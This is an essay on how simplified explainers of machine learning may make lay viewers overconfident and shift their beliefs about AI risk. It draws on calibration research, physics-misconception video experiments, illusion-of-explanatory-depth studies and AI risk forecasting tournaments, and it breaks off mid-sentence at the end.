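# How simplified explanations of machine learning shape beliefs about AI risk

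## What miscalibration means and how an explanation could cause it

Few people with a view on AI risk have ever trained a model. Most learned how the technology works from an explainer, meaning a short video, diagram, article or analogy for non-specialists. Explainers have to simplify, and a simple account can raise a person's confidence faster than their knowledge. The question is fairly new, and there is little direct evidence on whether explainers about machine learning have this effect or whether it then distorts beliefs about AI risk.

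A hypothetical schoolteacher, Marta, watches a ten-minute video on neural networks, similar to *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson, 2024), which was made for the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. The video describes a film script in which a person talks to an AI assistant, but the assistant's reply is missing. A machine that could predict a sensible next word for any text could fill in the reply one word at a time. Marta learns that the machine's predictions are determined by hundreds of billions of numbers, which start out random and are never set by hand. All of this is accurate. The next day a colleague asks her whether AI is dangerous, and for the first time she has an answer. She says no, because it only fills in words. She could as easily have said yes, because nobody chose the numbers and so nobody controls the machine. Either way, she would have felt that the video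 gave her enough support for her answer, when it supports neither.

### What is inside a trained model

The numbers in the video are the model's weights, also called parameters. A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of a word. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that might come next.

Training examples are pieces of real text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "Mary had a little lamb" as its example. The model receives only "Mary" and assigns probabilities to possible next words. The training procedure compares these with the word that follows in the text, "had", and adjusts the weights to make "had" more likely after "Mary".

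The loss measures how bad the prediction was. For one token the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "had" a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3; at 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 1 it is zero. Training repeats this over a huge amount of text, each time changing the weights a little in a direction that lowers the loss. Explainers often draw this procedure as a ball rolling downhill. The result is a trained model, a set of weights that stays fixed while people use it.

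A ten-minute video has little room to explain what developers do next. They usually train the model further on example answers and human preferences, as the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. This stage, called post-training, changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Developers then build a product around the model with instructions, tools, stored memory and filters. Marta uses this whole deployed system on her phone. Arguments about danger mostly concern how such a system behaves in situations unlike its training examples, and a low loss on the training text doesn't show how it will behave in them.

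### Measuring how sure is too sure

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments and is correct on about 70% of them. Overconfidence is the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds the share of correct answers.

Suppose Marta answers twenty questions about how trained models behave and estimates the probability that each answer is right. Her estimates average 80%, but she gets eleven right, or 55%, so she is overconfident by 25 percentage points. If her estimates had averaged 50%, she would have been slightly underconfident with the same score. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether someone is well calibrated.

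The average can also hide miscalibration. A person might be 90% sure on ten questions and 50% sure on another ten, and get seven right in each group. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 70%, so their overconfidence comes out at zero, even though they are no more accurate when sure than when unsure. To detect this, a researcher has to group the answers by stated confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each group.

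Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that psychologists had used "overconfidence" to mean overestimating one's own performance, wrongly ranking oneself above others, and being too certain that a belief is accurate. Rating each answer separately, as Marta did, mixes the first and third meanings, because someone who is too sure that absinthe is a precious stone both overestimates their score and is too certain of a fact. This matters little here, since the certainty is unjustified either way. Ranking is separate from both, since Marta may be right that she understands neural networks better than her colleagues do and still be 25 points too sure.

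Moore and Healy also showed that people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones, and that no vanity is needed to produce the pattern. In their model a person who has finished a quiz combines an earlier expectation *m* with a gut feeling *y* about how it went:

estimated score = *βm* + (1 − *β*)*y*, with *β* between 0 and 1.

Suppose she expected 5 out of 10, scored 3, and has a gut feeling of 3. With *β* at one half, she estimates 4. She overestimates by one point because she is sensibly cautious about a vague feeling. Someone who scored 9 would estimate 7 by the same rule. So if a researcher shows people a video, gives them a hard test and finds them overconfident, the video may not have caused the overconfidence. The researcher needs a comparison group that took the same test without watching the video.

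Asking people how well they understand AI is easier than testing them, but it is not a substitute. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) collected studies that gave the same people both a self-rating questionnaire and a test. The correlation between the two scores was .04 among 514 German-speaking adults and .05 in a sample of 2,131. Pooling these with a smaller study gave .055, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. All three studies came from one research programme, and the largest reported a correlation and a p-value that are inconsistent with each other, so the exact figure is uncertain. A correlation near zero means that people who rate themselves highly are hardly more likely to score well. It does not show that people are overconfident on average, because overestimates and underestimates could cancel out.

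Errors occur in both directions. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan and found that some groups rated themselves above their test results, some below, and some roughly in line with them. People like Marta appear in *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare*, where interviews suggested that many respondents who declared "high knowledge" of AI had a popular-science level of understanding. However, that observation appeared in only 6 of 13 interview sources, and no respondent had given a confidence rating that could be compared with a test score.

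### Ignorance, partial knowledge and misconception

A wrong answer on Marta's test could have several causes. In *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (2008), the education researcher Michelene Chi distinguishes missing knowledge, incomplete knowledge and knowledge that conflicts with the facts. In her examples, a student who has never heard that the heart has four chambers is missing a fact. A student who knows that the upper chambers are atria but has no name for the lower ones has correct but incomplete knowledge. A student who thinks the heart, rather than the lungs, puts oxygen back into the blood has a misconception and will make wrong predictions from it.

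The same division applies to AI. A person who has no idea how a chatbot produces its replies is ignorant. Marta, who knows that chatbots predict the next word but has never heard of post-training, has an incomplete belief. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up each reply in a store of copied text has a misconception, and will wrongly expect it to fail at any request nobody has written down before.

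The distinction affects what teaching can do. Chi reports that twelve eighth-grade students held 31 stable false beliefs about the circulatory system, and that they corrected 71% of these after reading a text containing sentences that refuted them. Other false beliefs are harder to correct. Telling a student that a thrown ball contains no internal force achieves little. Chi argues that this is because the student has put force in the wrong category, as a thing that objects carry. Whether adding a sentence to an explainer would correct a false belief about trained models depends largely on which kind of belief it is.

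Surveys are poor at distinguishing misconceptions from guesses. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Matthew Graham (2022) asked people factual questions on politics, science and COVID-19, recorded how certain they were, and asked again later. People who had been 100% certain of a correct answer still gave it a probability of about 0.95 the second time, while those who had been 100% certain of a falsehood dropped to about 0.75. Graham calls many of these wrong answers "miseducated" guesses, which people work out on the spot from something they half remember, and feel sure of as they do so. Simplified explanations of machine learning seem well suited to supplying such half-remembered material. A reader could then give the same wrong answer most times someone asks, without holding a fixed false belief.

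### True statements and false inferences

An explainer can cause miscalibration without containing an error. Lin argues that each common misconception about language models stretches something true. For example, a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so it does not learn from a conversation as it happens. But the company can store conversations and user profiles outside the model and insert parts of them into later prompts, and many of the privacy risks come from this. A viewer who learns only that the weights are fixed may conclude that the product remembers nothing about its users, and so worry too little. Another viewer, who sees a chatbot bring up something from last week, may conclude that its network absorbs every secret, and so worry about the wrong part of the product.

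So people can end up too reassured or too alarmed, and there is no reason to assume in advance that one error is more common. Lin makes a similar point about public debate. He argues that treating the models as mere parrots understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse, while treating them as near-persons draws attention to premature questions about their moral standing. His article is a conceptual analysis, so it explains how the false inferences work but doesn't measure how many people draw them after watching a given video.

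### The three-step hypothesis

The suspicion about Marta is that an explainer (1) left her with a false belief about trained models, (2) raised her confidence more than her accuracy, and (3) thereby shifted her beliefs about AI risk. Each claim could be true without the next, so each needs its own evidence.

For the first, researchers have to assign people at random to watch the explainer or something else, and then ask for predictions that a specific false belief would get wrong. For instance, they could ask whether a chatbot product could have access to the name of a user's dog if she had mentioned it in a different conversation the day before. A viewer who wrongly concluded from "the weights are fixed" that the product can't keep information between conversations will say no. Given Graham's results, the researchers should ask again some weeks later.

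Testing the second step requires measuring confidence and accuracy on the same questions, again with a comparison group. Suppose people like Marta who have not seen the video average 60% confidence and 50% correct, while those who have seen it average 80% and 55%. The video would have raised accuracy by 5 points but confidence by 20, increasing overconfidence from 10 points to 25. Judged by test scores alone, it would look like a success. Studies of the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people lower their rating of their own understanding after trying to explain a mechanism, provide less direct evidence on this step because they don't have to score answers as right or wrong.

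The third step is the hardest to establish, mostly because "thereby" means that the false belief itself must change the view of risk. A survey might find that people with false beliefs about AI are more or less worried than others, but worried people may simply choose different videos. Even in a randomised experiment, a grave narrator could raise worry without changing any belief about how AI works. A convincing test would compare two versions of an explainer that differ only in the misleading simplification, or correct the false belief afterwards and see whether the view of risk moves back.

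### Scoring a belief that has no answer key

Researchers can check Marta's predictions in the first two steps by running the model or reading how the product stores its data. For some hazards, they could also check her beliefs about risk. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of motor vehicle accidents, for which extensive statistics exist. They can't check her beliefs about catastrophes caused by advanced AI this way, because there is no record of past ones to compare them with.

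The best attempt to get around this was a 2022 forecasting tournament that brought together 169 subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The specialists were more pessimistic about AI, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to persuade, did not materially change either group's views. The organisers could later score 38 of the 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Accuracy on the scored questions had no detectable relation to beliefs about long-run risk,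 so trusting the more accurate forecasters would not settle the long-run question.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain why a track record helps so little here. Human extinction through AI resembles nothing in the record, the time horizon is long, and skill at ordinary forecasts is weak evidence of skill with very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of the first forecaster scoring better. They conclude that governments should set such numbers aside. That conclusion is open to dispute, since a government that refuses to estimate a risk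 still has to act as if it had some size, but the measurement problem remains even if they are wrong about policy.

Calibration is also a property of a set of judgments. In the tournament, the median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and a century without catastrophe would be compatible with both. An estimate is therefore not miscalibrated just because it is high or low. Researchers can, however, show that someone is unjustifiably certain about how a system works. If Marta puts the risk at one in a thousand because she is 95% sure that a chatbot can only repeat sentences from its training text, they can show that her reason is wrong. Her estimate might still be about right, but she would need a different argument for it.

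## Physics explainer videos and students' misconceptions

Physics education researchers have long studied how students with false beliefs respond to clear explanations, and some of their experiments used videos much like the one Marta watched. Nearly everyone brings beliefs about motion to a first physics lesson. A cyclist who stops pedalling soon rolls to a halt, so it seems obvious that an object needs a force to keep moving. Under Newton's laws, however, a net force changes an object's velocity, and a moving object with no net force on it continues at constant speed in a straight line. The bicycle stops because friction slows it. The false belief still works well enough in daily life, because people who hold it correctly predict that bicycles stop and that a wardrobe slides only while someone pushes it.

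Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) reported in *Force Concept Inventory* that conventional physics courses did little to change students' misconceptions, regardless of the teacher or teaching method. Most students coped by memorising isolated fragments. Hestenes later found that nearly 80% of students could state Newton's third law at the start of introductory college courses, but fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end.

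The test that gave the 1992 paper its name can distinguish these students. It has 30 multiple-choice questions in everyday language and, according to PhysPort's *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)*, a page for physics teachers, takes half an hour. In one question a large truck collides head-on with a small car, and students have to compare the forces the two vehicles exert on each other. The forces are equal, and the car comes off worse because the same force changes a light object's velocity more than a heavy one's, but it is tempting to answer that the truck exerts more force. The University of Maryland's *Evaluating Concept Learning*, a set of lecture slides, describes the wrong options as "malicious" because the designers took them from research on students' most common responses. A student who picks one has probably not chosen at random.

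Researchers disagree about how settled these beliefs are. *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations* (Muller and Sharma, 2007) summarises the dispute. Susan Carey and Stella Vosniadou treat students' ideas as coherent theories, and point out that many of them resemble theories scientists once held. Andrea diSessa thinks students have loose fragments of knowledge that they combine into an explanation when someone asks for one. That would explain why the same student gives different answers when the setting changes, and why learning is so gradual. In the collision, for instance, the intuition that the small car "reacts more" is correct for its change in velocity but not for the force. If students hold theories, one good refutation could correct many predictions at once, whereas if they hold fragments, a student who has understood the juggling ball example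 may still get the bicycle example wrong.

### Muller's four videos

Derek Muller, who later created the YouTube channel Veritasium, studied this problem for his doctorate at the University of Sydney. In *Saying the wrong thing* (*Journal of Computer Assisted Learning*, 2008), Muller, Bewes and colleagues recruited 678 first-year physics students. They answered 26 questions online, watched one of four randomly assigned videos on Newton's first and second laws, and answered the same questions again. Most of the questions came from the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, and three came from a similar test, the Force Concept Inventory.

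All four videos contained the same correct physics. In the plain exposition, the narrator explained that gravity is the only force on a juggling ball in flight, and that it stays constant. The extended exposition added asides, such as why beginners practise juggling with scarves, to match the length of the longest of the other videos. In the refutation, the narrator also described the common misconception that the hand's push stays in the ball and gradually dies away until gravity takes over, and explained that this confuses velocity with force. In the dialogue, an actor playing a student defended the same misconception, and a tutor asked him why, if the push and gravity balance at the top, the ball doesn't carry on as it is.

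There were reasons to expect the misconceptions to do harm. They made the videos longer and gave viewers more to keep in mind, and a viewer can't flick back to the correct version as easily as a reader can. Earlier research on written refutations had mostly found benefits, but some readers had found support for their false beliefs in texts that refuted them too indirectly. Muller and colleagues reported these results, with scores out of 26:

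| Video | Length (min:s) | Students | Median before | Median after | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exposition | 7:02 | 91 | 8 | 9 | 1.77 |
| Extended exposition | 11:22 | 95 | 8 | 12 | 2.41 |
| Refutation | 9:33 | 86 | 7.5 | 14 | 4.41 |
| Dialogue | 11:22 | 92 | 8.5 | 16 | 4.77 |

Students gained more from the refutation and the dialogue than from the plain exposition, on average by about four-fifths of a standard deviation (effect sizes of 0.79 and 0.83). Extra time explains only a little of this, since the dialogue's lead was 3.0 points over the plain exposition and still 2.4 points over the equally long extended exposition. Students with little or ordinary preparation in physics gained significantly more from the misconception videos. Advanced students showed differences in the same direction, but these were not significant, perhaps because their median score after the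 videos was already 85%.

Muller and colleagues analysed only 364 of the 678 students. They excluded 116 who never finished the second test, 75 who watched more than one video, 57 who rushed a test in under four minutes, and 66 others. Most of these exclusions depended on what students did after random assignment, which may have made the groups less comparable, although their scores on the first test did not differ significantly. Students took the second test straight after the video, so the experiment didn't measure whether the gains lasted. Even so, it is good evidence for a weak version of the first step. A clear and correct explainer can leave a false belief in place, and a few sentences of refutation can change that belief for some viewers.

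### Whether the plain video raised confidence

People often retell this experiment as one about confidence. According to THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015), the plain videos "just bolstered the confidence" that students had in their incorrect theories. Muller gave a similar account in a talk transcribed in Hubstaff's *English Transcription Sample*. He said that the average score rose from 6.0 to only 6.3 after the plain video, while confidence rose by about a point, and he concluded that a clear summary is "worse than no instruction at all".

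The results in the journal article are less dramatic than those in the talk. The average gain after the plain exposition was 1.77 points, about six times the gain in the talk. Muller may have been quoting the scores of the least prepared students, whose median after the videos was 23%, or 6 out of 26, but he doesn't say so in the talk. The article also contains no confidence ratings. Because every student watched a video, the experiment could not have shown that watching a plain one is worse than watching none.

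Muller and Sharma report confidence ratings from a 2006 experiment with the same four videos, apparently the same experiment, in which students rated how sure they were of their answers on a seven-point scale. Confidence rose by between 0.6 and 0.7 points in every group, with no significant difference between the videos. It rose about as much after the plain exposition as after the refutation, from which students learned more than twice as much.

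A crude conversion gives a rough idea of how this affected calibration. If the seven-point scale ran evenly from no confidence to certainty, a rise of 0.65 would be about 11 percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points after the plain exposition and by 17 or 18 after the refutation and the dialogue. On that reading, confidence rose slightly more than accuracy after the plain video and less than accuracy after the misconception videos. But a seven-point rating isn't a probability, and a different conversion could easily eliminate a gap of four percentage points.

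These averages also don't show that students became surer of their wrong answers, because they combine right answers with wrong ones. Muller and Sharma use the word "imagine" to introduce a student who says that a book sliding down a ramp at constant speed must have a larger force pulling it down than holding it back. After the video she gives the same wrong answer, and her confidence rises from five to six, but she may be hypothetical. The study also had no group that watched nothing, so part of the rise in average confidence might come from seeing the same questions a second time. This is suggestive evidence for the second step, but it is weaker than the retellings make it sound.

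Muller's explanation for the plain video's failure is still plausible. He argues that students who think they already know the subject don't watch closely, so they miss where the video contradicts them. In a 2007 experiment, students reported putting less mental effort into plain videos than into ones that discussed misconceptions. Some remembered the plain video as agreeing with them. One told Muller that the narrator had described a ball "slowly decreasing in force", though the narrator had said that the only force was constant. Students also called the plain video clear and easy to understand, and the dialogue confusing. That fits the easiness effect, in which simplified science makes readers trust their own judgement more, and it suggests that viewers' praise for a video is a poor guide to how much they learned from it.

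### When the explainer itself is wrong

Muller's videos were all accurate, but many online videos are not. The German channel simpleclub introduced force by saying that a car "has got a lot of force", which encourages the idea that objects store force. By June 2021 the video had nearly 600,000 views, 7,441 likes and 153 dislikes. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested how such an explanation affects beginners. They randomly assigned 149 trainee primary-school teachers to one of two videos, each just over two minutes long, with the same narrator and animations. In the correct version, a golf ball stops rolling because friction acts on it, while in the other it stops because it has used up its stored force.

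Each test question offered two correct options and two that fit the misconception. Students who watched the misconception video chose 65% of the misconception options afterwards, up from 34%, while those who watched the correct video went from 33% to 35%. The share of correct options chosen rose from 45% to 63% after the correct video, but only from 48% to 50% after the misconception video. Some of the misled students must therefore have accepted both kinds of answer, which looks more like diSessa's loose fragments than a coherent theory.

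Both groups felt that they had understood. On a scale from 1 (strongest belief) to 5 (weakest), the misled group averaged 1.66 and the other group 1.71, a difference that chance could easily explain. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had predicted that the misconception would feel more convincing than the truth, and it didn't. Their finding is arguably more worrying, because viewers couldn't tell from their sense of understanding that anything was wrong. Here an explainer clearly caused a false belief. The experiment is weaker evidence for the second step, a rise in viewers' belief that they understand, because the researchers measured that belief only after the video. They also note that students may have trusted the video because it came with a university study, and that misconceptions further from everyday experience might be less persuasive.

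### Giving viewers something to do

Viewers who overrate their understanding of a video might judge it more accurately after trying to apply what they learned. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) tested this with another group of trainee primary-school teachers and a video about energy in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, which the *International Journal of Science Education* published in 2026. Of the 244 students in their first study, 184 completed the main session. About half of these got 30 minutes to apply the video to new cases, such as a car driving uphill with friction. Their average belief in their own understanding fell from 3.60 to 3.30 on a five-point scale where 5 is the strongest, an effect size of 0.69. Students who only watched the video averaged 3.59. The two groups scored almost the same on the knowledge test, with 49% and 50% correct, so the task lowered confidence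 without measurably improving students' knowledge of physics.

That could still be an improvement in calibration, but the evidence for it is thin. Belief in understanding had a correlation of 0.36 with test scores after the task, compared with 0.21 in the video-only group. In groups of about 90 people, a difference that small could easily be chance. The questionnaire also changed between the two measurements. Some items about how clear the video was had to be removed or replaced with items about the task, and people are less likely to rate a demanding task as easy.

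A second study, with 175 participants, compared demanding tasks with simple ones. Belief fell from 3.57 to 3.21 among students who applied the ideas to new cases, but only from 3.70 to 3.53 among those who repeated the video's content in their own words. At the follow-up a month later, belief was lowest in the video-only group, at 2.49, so any illusion the video had created seems to have faded by itself. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer argue that the tasks still had a lasting benefit, because belief matched knowledge better among students who had done a task. But only 48 of the 101 students who completed the main session came back, and the video-only group had known less physics from the start.

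Another study gives some support for adding questions. *Does watching an explainer video help learning with subsequent text?*, an online experiment with 133 students of teaching and psychology, found that the video helped students learn from the later text only when it came with prompt questions.

### What people already believe about AI

A plain explainer about neural networks would fail the way Muller's did only if viewers already held a belief that it contradicts and didn't notice the contradiction. People don't grow up using language models the way they grow up throwing objects, so any such belief has to come from experience with something else, most obviously other minds, ordinary software or search engines. The physics experiments can't show how common any of these beliefs are.

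Until recently, almost anything that could hold a fluent conversation was a person. Someone who applies that experience to a chatbot will expect it to learn from a mistake it has just apologised for. They may also take its words as a report of its intentions, and be alarmed by a reply about wanting to escape or reassured by a polite one. Vocabulary can make this worse. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer point out that the stored-force misconception is especially common among German speakers, who use *Kraft*, the word for force, almost interchangeably with the words for power and energy. The machine learning terms "learning", "memory" and "attention" are borrowed from psychology, and a viewer can easily hear the everyday meaning when the narrator intends the technical one.

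Programmers write the instructions in ordinary software, and when something goes wrong they find the faulty line and fix it. Marta's video explained that nobody sets a model's weights by hand. Like Muller's students, she could agree with every sentence and still expect the company to find the line behind a harmful reply and delete it. That belief is reassuring if she thinks the company will fix the problem, but alarming if she concludes that somebody must have written the harmful reply on purpose.

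People who use search engines could assume that a chatbot also looks up its answers. Unlike the belief that a ball stores force, which is wrong for every ball, this one is sometimes right. A trained model working alone doesn't look anything up, but some deployed systems search the web before they reply. A narrator who told viewers that chatbots never look anything up would replace one false belief with another.

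A test in the style of the Force Concept Inventory could draw on all of these beliefs. Suppose a company learns that its chatbot, which has no web search, sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. Students have to say what the company can do about it:

- find the line of code that produces the advice and delete it
- remove the stored answer that the chatbot has been copying
- explain the mistake to the chatbot in a conversation, so that it knows better with everyone
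- train the model further or add a filter, and then test it, without being certain about questions nobody has tried

Only the last option is right, and each of the others follows from a different prior belief. To build a real test, researchers would first have to interview people and collect their mistakes, because a wrong option that nobody chooses can't be used to identify a misconception.

Beliefs about AI may be less stable than beliefs about motion. Every bicycle that rolls to a halt seems to confirm that motion needs a force, whereas a chatbot gives its users mixed evidence. The same person could treat it as a mind when it apologises and as a calculator when it gives a figure. If so, diSessa's picture of fragmented intuitions fits better than the idea of a coherent theory, and a single refutation would correct only some of that person's predictions. On many technical points, viewers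 may have no belief. A plain explanation might then work well, and a narrator who brought up a misconception could even introduce it. Muller's advanced students were not harmed by hearing about misconceptions, but they mostly knew the right answers already, so they are a poor guide to how beginners would react.

Refuting a misconception takes little time. Muller's refutation added two and a half minutes to the plain video. A narrator explaining neural networks could say that many people think a chatbot contains a list of rules and that a programmer can delete a bad one, then explain that its behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together. In a task like Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's, viewers could also predict how a chatbot will handle an unfamiliar request, then try the request several times, since the replies can vary.

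Keeping the refutations correct is the harder problem. The truck and the car still exert equal forces on each other, as they did in 1992, but whether a chatbot can report yesterday's news depends on the product and when someone uses it. Questions about mechanism, such as whether a conversation changes the weights, have steadier answers, but people worried about AI mostly want to know how it will behave. A video that corrects a misconception about behaviour may become wrong after the next release and mislead people who watch it later.

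## Overrating one's own understanding: zippers, policies and easy science videos

Both the trainee teachers who watched the misleading golf-ball video and those who watched the correct one felt they had understood it. Psychologists have studied this feeling of understanding with zippers, government policies and summaries of research. Most of their results bear on the second step of the three-step hypothesis, that an explainer raises confidence more than accuracy. The policy experiments also bear on the third step, because they tested whether people's opinions change when they realise they understand less than they thought.

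### Explaining a zipper

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 things worked, such as zippers and can openers. Next, they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, showing how each step caused the next. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and finally rated their understanding again.

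The ratings fell by about half a standard deviation (0.49), according to a calculation based on two of the original studies. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating at the end would have been at about the 31st percentile at the start. So people typically found that they had overrated their understanding, but not that they knew nothing.

Marta might rate her understanding of how a neural network learns at 5. If she had to write an explanation, she could say that the computer compares its guess with the real next word and adjusts the numbers. She would then have to explain how the computer works out which of several hundred billion numbers to raise and which to lower. She probably didn't notice while watching the video that she couldn't explain this.

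Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge less for facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and film plots. One likely reason is that people test their knowledge of a fact as they rate it. Someone who wonders whether she knows the capital of Peru either thinks of Lima or doesn't. But if she wonders whether she understands zippers, she can picture the teeth and the slider, and may mistake that picture for an explanation.

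*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that people may also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. English adds to the confusion because "How does this work?" can be a request for either. Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. A person who uses a chatbot every day could likewise rate her understanding of it highly because she knows how to use it.

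The standard explanation, which Gaviria and Corredor attribute to Keil, is that people mistake knowing roughly what kind of thing something is for being able to explain it. For instance, someone who can list the disasters associated with climate change may assume she understands how greenhouse gases interact with infrared light. This explanation is incomplete, because graduates overestimate their ability to explain topics from their own degree, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. A computer science degree might therefore make someone more prone to the illusion about neural networks, although nobody in that research seems to have tested this.

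People also overrate their understanding of a topic more when they think that others in their community understand it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, adds that the illusion could grow when people wrongly believe that a source has given them a deep explanation. This fits the worry about explainers, but it is a conjecture. In Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, the first ratings came before any explanation, so the experiments show that people overrate themselves without help from a video, but not that a video makes it worse.

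### Lower ratings for things nobody explained

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) describes three preregistered experiments in which people who tried to explain one phenomenon afterwards reported knowing less about unrelated ones. This doesn't fit the usual interpretation of the zipper experiment, which is that people try to explain the mechanism, run into specific gaps in their knowledge, and lower their rating to match. If that were so, explaining a zipper should not change how well people think they understand snow.

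A University of Waterloo thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, reports six experiments on the same question. After explaining one thing, participants generally lowered their ratings of how well they understood it, and also their ratings for things they had not explained. For example, they reported understanding speedometers less well after explaining helicopters or zippers. The thesis concludes that when people fail to explain something, they notice gaps in their knowledge of it and, for a while, feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

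This makes the size of the drop harder to interpret. Suppose that after people explain zippers, their ratings for zippers fall by one point and their ratings for snow fall by 0.6 points. Only the remaining 0.4 would be specific to zippers. The rest could reflect a general loss of confidence, or a stricter use of the scale by people who now know how much a full explanation involves. A researcher who asked Marta to explain neural networks would also have to ask her about something unrelated. Otherwise, the researcher might mistake a general loss of confidence for a finding about AI.

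The general dip in ratings doesn't rule out the illusion. In the thesis, ChatGPT graded participants' explanations. Ratings fell further among people whose explanations were worse than their first ratings implied, but only for the items they had explained. Comparing what people claimed with what they could do is closer to a measure of calibration than the ratings alone.

The contrast with other kinds of knowledge looks less firm than it did in 2002. The thesis found no illusion for common procedures, in line with the earlier work, but it did find one for familiar film plots. When common procedures were part of the design used in two of the earlier experiments, participants showed no illusion at all. The result seems to depend partly on what else people have to rate, so the effect of half a standard deviation can't be assumed to carry over to chatbots. Researchers in explainable AI, who study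 how people understand the decisions of AI systems, have nevertheless looked for the same illusion among users of those systems.

### Policies and political opinions

If people hold strong opinions because they think they understand an issue, showing them that they don't should make them more moderate. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested this with 198 Americans and six policies, including sanctions on Iran, a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants rated their understanding of all six, explained in detail how two of them worked, and then rated their understanding of those two again. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

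Some participants also rated their position on each policy before and after explaining it, from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). The researchers measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint of 4, so it ranged from 0 to 3. Average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. People might have felt obliged to back down after giving a poor explanation, so the researchers had a separate group state their positions only after explaining. That group's average extremity was 1.19, also lower than the first group's starting average.

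The effect seemed to depend on explaining the mechanism. In a second experiment, with 112 participants, some people listed reasons for their position instead of explaining how the policy worked, and their positions didn't change. In a third, 92 participants could donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Among those with the strongest initial positions, people who had explained a policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons. Fernbach and colleagues argued that explaining a policy forces people to confront their ignorance, whereas they can base reasons on values or hearsay.

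The effect on opinions has not held up. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second and third experiments with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, but the extremity of their positions did not change. Because the explanation task did lower felt understanding, a failure of the task can't account for the missing effect on opinions. The samples were also several times larger than the original ones.

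Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 citizens of Hong Kong after the period of conflict there, using more controversial policies. They found that people's positions were more extreme when they articulated their understanding. The research-methods organisation FORRT, in its record of replications, lists both follow-ups as failures to replicate the original paper, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*.

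Steven Sloman, who co-wrote the original study, later ran another with Vives, which Gaviria and Corredor cite as a further case of people overrating their understanding of the consequences of policy proposals. The evidence for the illusion is therefore fairly strong for policies. It is not well established that exposing the illusion makes people more moderate, and the Hong Kong result is a reason to doubt even the direction of the effect.

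People can realize they understand less than they thought and keep the same opinion, because the opinion may never have depended on that understanding. Someone who supports a flat tax because she thinks it fair can admit that she can't explain how it would affect revenue and still support it. Similarly, Marta might concede that she has no idea how a computer adjusts its weights and still think AI is safe or dangerous based on whether she trusts the companies.

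Marta's case differs from these experiments, though. The participants mostly had opinions on well-known political issues already, and the researchers lowered their sense of understanding. Marta had no opinion on AI until a video raised her sense of understanding. Gaining confidence could lead someone to form a view even if losing it later doesn't make her give the view up, but the policy experiments didn't test that.

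### When science is easy to follow

Research on the easiness effect comes closer to Marta's situation, because it varies the explanation that people receive. Scharrer and colleagues (2017) used real articles on medical topics, from both popular science magazines and magazines for experts. According to the review in *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), members of the public were more confident about judging a scientific claim for themselves after reading the easier articles, and felt less need to consult an expert. Scharrer's group has also found the effect for climate policy, and other researchers have found it for technology, social psychology and educational research.

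Until recently all of this work used text. The 2025 paper reports an experiment at the University of Cologne with 179 students, none of whom studied psychology. Each watched four animated summaries of psychology studies, averaging about two minutes. In one version the narrator read a plain-language summary. In the other the narrator read the scientific abstract, and the animation included more of the technical apparatus, such as hierarchical regression. Students rated their agreement with four statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally):

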